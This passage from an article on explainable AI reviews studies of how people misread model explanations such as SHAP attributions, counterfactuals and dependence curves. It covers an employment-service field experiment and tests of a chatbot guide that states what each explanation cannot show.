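Professionals can also make worse decisions when an explanation conflicts with their beliefs. In a field experiment at a public employment service, counsellors used a model that predicted which jobseekers were at risk of long-term unemployment. One group also saw SHAP attributions, and their decisions were worse when the attributions showed a feature about which they held a conflicting belief. The researchers think that such a feature draws attention away from other relevant ones, and that people then give it too much weight as a cause.

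For example, a counsellor who believes that age doesn't affect how easily people find work might see that age raised a jobseeker's predicted risk. She may then focus so much on age that she overlooks a long gap in the jobseeker's employment history.

The counsellor and the attribution could both be right. Age might help the model predict unemployment because it correlates with something the service doesn't record, such as outdated training, even if age has no effect of its own. The attribution describes the model, so it contradicts her belief about the world only if she reads it as a claim about what causes unemployment. A note like Tešić and Hahn's might help her see this, but it wouldn't direct her attention back to the employment gap.

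This experiment is closer to real use than the others, which asked members of the public about hypothetical friends, patients and borrowers. It also suggests that accurate explanations can harm even people who know the subject well.

### Why more explanations were not enough

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, the study of disease models, recommended showing people a second explanation with the missing information when they read too much into the first. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tried this in interviews with nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning.

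The researchers interviewed participants about Alex, an imaginary applicant for a higher credit limit, whose application a neural network had scored at 31. Participants saw three explanations of the score: an attribution, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. After each explanation, the researchers asked which features had affected the score most, whether a feature had raised or lowered it, what would happen if the feature increased, and what Alex could change to score 50. No single explanation contained enough information to answer all four questions.

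Participants usually understood what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer, they seldom said so, and invented a rule for working it out:

| Explanation | What people inferred from it | People, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | How the score would respond if a feature increased | 4 |
| Attribution | What Alex should change | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which features mattered most to the current score | 7 |
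| Curves | Which features mattered most to the current score | 9 |
| Curves | How the model would treat other applicants | 9 |

One person saw that three features had negative credits and concluded that their values were too low and Alex should increase them. But a value can count against someone because it is too high. Suppose the model gives its best scores to people with three loans, and Alex has six. The number of loans then gets a negative credit, and a seventh loan would lower his score further.

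Another participant mistakenly thought that the feature with the steepest curve must have affected the score most. A steep curve means that changing the feature would change the score a lot, but the feature's current value may have contributed little. In the salary model, renting a penthouse would have raised Tom's prediction by 6, but his lack of one had a credit of only −1.2.

The researchers then put all three explanations on one screen, so that the answer to every question was available. People still tended to rely on the explanation they liked best. They treated the others as confirmation when they seemed to agree and otherwise ignored them. One participant inferred from a curve that the number of loans had helped Alex, and took the fact that the counterfactual explanation didn't mention the number of loans as further proof.

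A chatbot that gave a suitable explanation for each question did little better. One participant still believed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones, even after seeing an attribution that ranked the features by importance. Nobody had told the participant why the counterfactual could not show which features were most important, so they had no reason to change their mind.

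Xuan and colleagues call an explanation *leaky* when people need to know how it was made to tell what it can show. Nine interviews are too few to show how common the errors are, but they suggest why extra information might not correct them.

### A guide that says what an explanation cannot show

Xuan and colleagues redesigned the chatbot to correct the first misreading before it offered anything new. Their guide handles each question in four steps:

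1. It works out what the person wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that.
3. If not, it says why.
4. It then shows an explanation that can answer the question.

For example, someone looking at the curves might ask which feature matters most. The guide replies that each curve shows how the score would change if one feature varied while the others stayed fixed, not how much that feature contributed to the current score. It then displays an attribution. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, but ordinary software calculates the explanations. The designers also wrote a list of each explanation's purpose, method and limits, so the language model does not have to infer them.

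An online test of the guide included 316 people, who saw either attributions or curves. One group saw only the explanation and a brief description of it, another used a version of the guide that stopped after the third step, and the last used the full guide. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The explanation did not contain the answers to six of these questions, for which the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

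| | Explanation only | Guide without step 4 | Full guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions: recognised unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves: recognised unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Attributions: answered the other questions correctly | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

People improved greatly even though the chatbot was absent during the test, so they must have learned something from it. They also did better on the answerable questions, so they do not seem to have simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often regardless of the question. The chatbot could have taught them that habit, since 77.5 per cent of the questions they asked went beyond the explanation, and they had probably read many times that it could not answer them.

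Extra time could explain some of the gain, since people with a chatbot took about 16 minutes to complete the study, compared with 10 for those without. It cannot explain the full guide's advantage over the shorter version, because those two groups took almost the same time. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people understand the limits of one explanation better when they can compare it with another that does answer their question.

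The experiment did not test the ordinary chatbot, which supplies a suitable explanation without discussing the first one. The evidence that this chatbot is not enough comes only from the nine interviews, so the third step's separate contribution is less certain than the fourth's. People were also tested right after the training, on two kinds of explanation in one setting. Even with the full guide, they gave a definite answer to more than a third of the questions that had no definite answer.

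People who saw attributions rated them as less detailed when the chatbot only pointed out the attributions' limits, but the full guide reversed this effect. A company that judges its explanations by customer ratings might therefore remove an effective warning.

### Matching the remedy to the error

The remedies address different mistakes, and the evidence for them varies:

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Evidence |
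|---|---|---|
| A note that AI systems learn correlations | Treating a feature as a cause of the outcome | Recommendations fell to about the level of people who saw no explanation |
| Testing people and showing their results | Overestimating one's understanding of the model | Self-ratings fell by about 0.9 and 1.1 points out of 7 |
| Several explanations together | Reading too much into one explanation of the model | In nine interviews, people often kept their first interpretation |
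| A guide that states limits and then answers the question | Reading too much into one explanation of the model | People recognised 37 to 44 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions |

Testing people does not by itself teach them how a model works, but it makes them more realistic about what they know, which can be useful before they rely on the model. In the loan study, 85 per cent of those who took part with a researcher and 69 per cent of those who took part online agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. One participant said that repeating it would have taught him much more.

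The guide has the largest measured benefit, but only for errors about the model. Its ten test questions were about what would make the AI system predict a score of 50, not what would make an applicant better able to repay. Someone could answer them all correctly and still treat the score's inputs as causes of creditworthiness. The correlation note warns people against wrong conclusions about the world but doesn't help them understand the model.

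Designers could combine the two. The guide already lists what each explanation cannot show, and designers could add that none of the explanations shows what would happen to the real outcome. A person who asked whether to rent a penthouse to earn more would then get a correction when they needed it, instead of relying on a general warning they might have forgotten.

To test such a guide, researchers would need to ask about the model and the world separately. After reading the penthouse explanation, participants could say whether renting a penthouse would change the prediction, which it would, and whether it would change the friend's pay, which it would not. Tešić and Hahn asked only about pay, so we cannot tell from their results whether the note that corrected the error about pay also made people wrongly doubt what the explanation said about the model.
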